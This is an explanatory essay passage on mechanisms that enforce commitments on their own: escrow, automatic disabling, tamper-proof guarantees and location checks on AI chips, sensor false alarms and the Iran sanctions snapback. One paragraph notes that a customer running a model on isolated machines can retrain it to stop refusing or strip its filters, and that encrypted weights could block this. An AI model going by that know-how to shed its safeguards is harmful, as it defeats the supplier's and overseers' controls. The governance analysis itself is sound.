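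Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 suggests that the risk of losing even a large sum held abroad may not deter a determined government. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves within days of the invasion. However, Russia had never agreed to forfeit this money and may not have expected to lose it.

### Automatic disabling

Automatic disabling requires no third party. If sensors detect that the owner has struck first, a mechanism locks or destroys systems that the owner needs. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres.

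The designers would have to decide how long the penalty lasts and whether anyone can stop it. A one-month shutdown would do less damage after a false alarm than permanent destruction, but a successful attacker might easily endure it. An override would protect an innocent country from a faulty sensor, but a guilty country could use it too.

### Guarantees on AI chips

A mechanism on AI chips could enforce rules about computation even if the chips' owner later objected. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that handles all data entering or leaving the chip. The second processor could block work that breaks a set of rules. It could also sign statements about the chip's work, such as that a model was trained with less than a given amount of computing power. If someone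 opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key and could permanently disable the chip.

The most useful rule for a supplier would cover a model that runs on the customer's own machines. Today, a customer with an isolated network can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, or run it without the filters. The supplier could prevent both by encrypting the weights so that only approved devices could run them, and only with the filters in place.

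The chip cannot observe the battlefield. Several governments could jointly control its rules and refuse to renew them after a first strike, but Petrie and colleagues suggest updating the rules about every three months. If a strike came at a random point between updates, the chips would keep running for another six weeks on average. Daily updates would shorten the delay, but an enemy could then shut the chips down by cutting their connection for a day.

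Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure. Current AI chips have some of the encryption and signing functions needed. Patell and Guest report an estimate that the full technology might take several more years.

Location checks are much closer to use. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

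d ≤ ct/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 17 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is somewhere closer. A smuggler can delay a reply and make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer without copying its secret key to another device.

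On 30 November 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for customers that refuse.

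The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks. In March, the industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who backs the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

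The bill would not require a lock. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, notes that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to confirm its licence before running.

| Mechanism | Input | Decision rule | Output | What others must verify | Readiness in 2026 |
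|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | A code | Is the code correct? | Someone can arm the weapon | Who holds the codes | In service |
| Area limit | The weapon's position | Is it inside the permitted area? | The weapon works or shuts down | The software, map and position data | In use on some civilian drones |
| Active shield | Sensor data on the enemy | Has the enemy attacked? | The weapon unlocks or fires | The sensors, the lock and the rest of the arsenal | A proposal |
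| Escrow | Evidence of a breach | Has the depositor struck first? | The holder keeps or destroys the deposit | That the holder can and will act | A proposal |
| Automatic disabling | Sensor data on the owner | Has the owner struck first? | Key systems stop working | The trigger, and that no spare systems exist | A proposal |
| Guarantee on an AI chip | Data and instructions passing through the chip | Does the work follow the rules? | A signed statement, or the chip stops | The enclosure, software and supply chain | Some components exist |
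| Chip location check | The time a reply takes | Is it short enough? | A report on where the chip is | That nobody has copied its key | In limited use |

### Judging who attacked first

Active shields and automatic disabling both need a machine that can establish who attacked first, but sensors are much better at detecting that an attack has happened. The Soviet Perimeter system, in service since 1985, can pass on a launch order after its light, seismic, radiation and pressure sensors register a nuclear strike, without evidence of how the war began. A lock against first strikes would also have to account for a cyberattack or a militia raid that the other side denied.

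Warning systems have failed even when nobody was trying to fool them. In November 1979 American computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because of data from a training exercise. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. People recognised both alarms as false, but an active shield that relied on the same data would have unlocked.

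The harm from an error depends on the mechanism. The sensors in the weapon lock described below are meant to detect an enemy attack, while those used for automatic disabling are meant to detect a first strike by the owner.

| Mechanism | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon lock | The owner can strike first, and the rival loses its protection | The owner's weapons stay locked while it is under attack |
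| Automatic disabling | An innocent owner loses key systems, perhaps just before a real attack | The owner strikes first and pays nothing |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors give a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is

1 − 0.9999^3650 ≈ 0.31.

If two independent sets of sensors had to agree, the chance would fall to about 0.004 per cent. But if each set detected 95 per cent of real attacks, the two would agree on only about 90 per cent of them. These figures cover only accidents. The second set would add no protection against someone who found a way to fool both at once.

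Both sides would have a reason to fake or hide attacks. The owner of a locked weapon could unlock it by faking an enemy attack, and the enemy could keep it locked by hiding a real one. If the weapon were instead disabled automatically when its owner struck first, the enemy would want to fake a first strike and the owner would want to hide one.

Patell and Guest think jamming a signal may often be easier than forging a signed message, which would make weapon locks easier for an enemy to defeat. But with radar or seismic sensors, creating a false signal may be easier than completely suppressing a real one.

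The designers also have to choose whether the weapon lock opens or stays shut when the sensors stop transmitting. If it opens, the owner can cut its own cable and attack, but if it stays shut, the enemy can cut the cable and attack while the owner's weapons are locked. The two governments would find it hard to agree on a design, since each would favour tests that it secretly knew how to fool.

### The automatic return of sanctions on Iran

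The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a self-executing penalty, known as snapback, that needed no sensors. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions. If any participant reported a serious breach to the Council, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, and Iran's allies could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

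The drafters let a participant's complaint start the countdown to the penalty, which avoided the question of who broke the agreement first. That question mattered because the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. But the penalty depended on somebody being willing to complain, and Britain, France and Germany waited until August 2025, about six years after Iran's first breaches.

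The mechanism then worked as designed. According to Izvestia's *Процедура невозврата*, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay on 26 September, and six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force two days later. The Russian newspaper complained that the ban on vetoes had let three Western countries act almost alone.

The threat of renewed sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions themselves. TRT World's *Economic apocalypse or just another day in Iran?* reported that Iran signed an agreement in Cairo in early September to resume nuclear inspections. Iran declared the agreement void in November. Its currency fell to a record low of 1.11 million rials to the dollar when the sanctions returned. Iran was already under heavy American sanctions and had been at war with Israel in June, so the renewed sanctions explain only part of its economic trouble.

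The sanctions did not settle the nuclear dispute or keep the peace. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum ending more than three months of war (Arab News, *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal*, 2026), while the Security Council was still divided over the sanctions. In September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring the sanctions (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Snapback could legally restore the sanctions despite Russian and Chinese objections, but it could not make either country enforce them.

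### Hidden systems, replacements and secrecy

A lock reassures a rival only about the weapons or chips that have it. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries, despite years of export controls. If location checks covered 99 per cent of 5 million advanced chips, 50,000 would remain unchecked, enough to fill a large data centre.

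The owner could also build replacements without the lock. Governments dealt with this problem for missiles under a 1987 treaty, which put American inspectors at the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah. A missile stage needs a truck or a railway wagon to move it, but a copy of an unrestricted AI model fits on a disk that an inspector could easily miss. Patell and Guest suggest that automatic disabling could also punish attempts to build unlocked systems, though someone would have to detect the attempt first.

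An owner at war would have a strong reason to remove the locks. Petrie and colleagues say it is very difficult to keep a military from swapping the guaranteed chip out of a drone once a conflict starts. A lock that takes months to remove could still prevent a sudden attack and give a rival some warning, provided the rival could see the work. If the owner removed the lock secretly, the rival might keep relying on it.

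To check a lock, a rival has to examine it closely, which may also reveal how the weapon works or how to disable it. In the early 1990s China asked the United States for help with permissive action links, and the Clinton administration refused because the information would have revealed too much about American warheads. Pakistan also discussed the technology with Washington but worried that an American lock would contain a hidden off switch.

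China has similar suspicions about AI chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied building in any such backdoor. Petrie and colleagues would publish the entire design of their device so that every government could inspect it, but each government would still have to check that the factory had followed that design.
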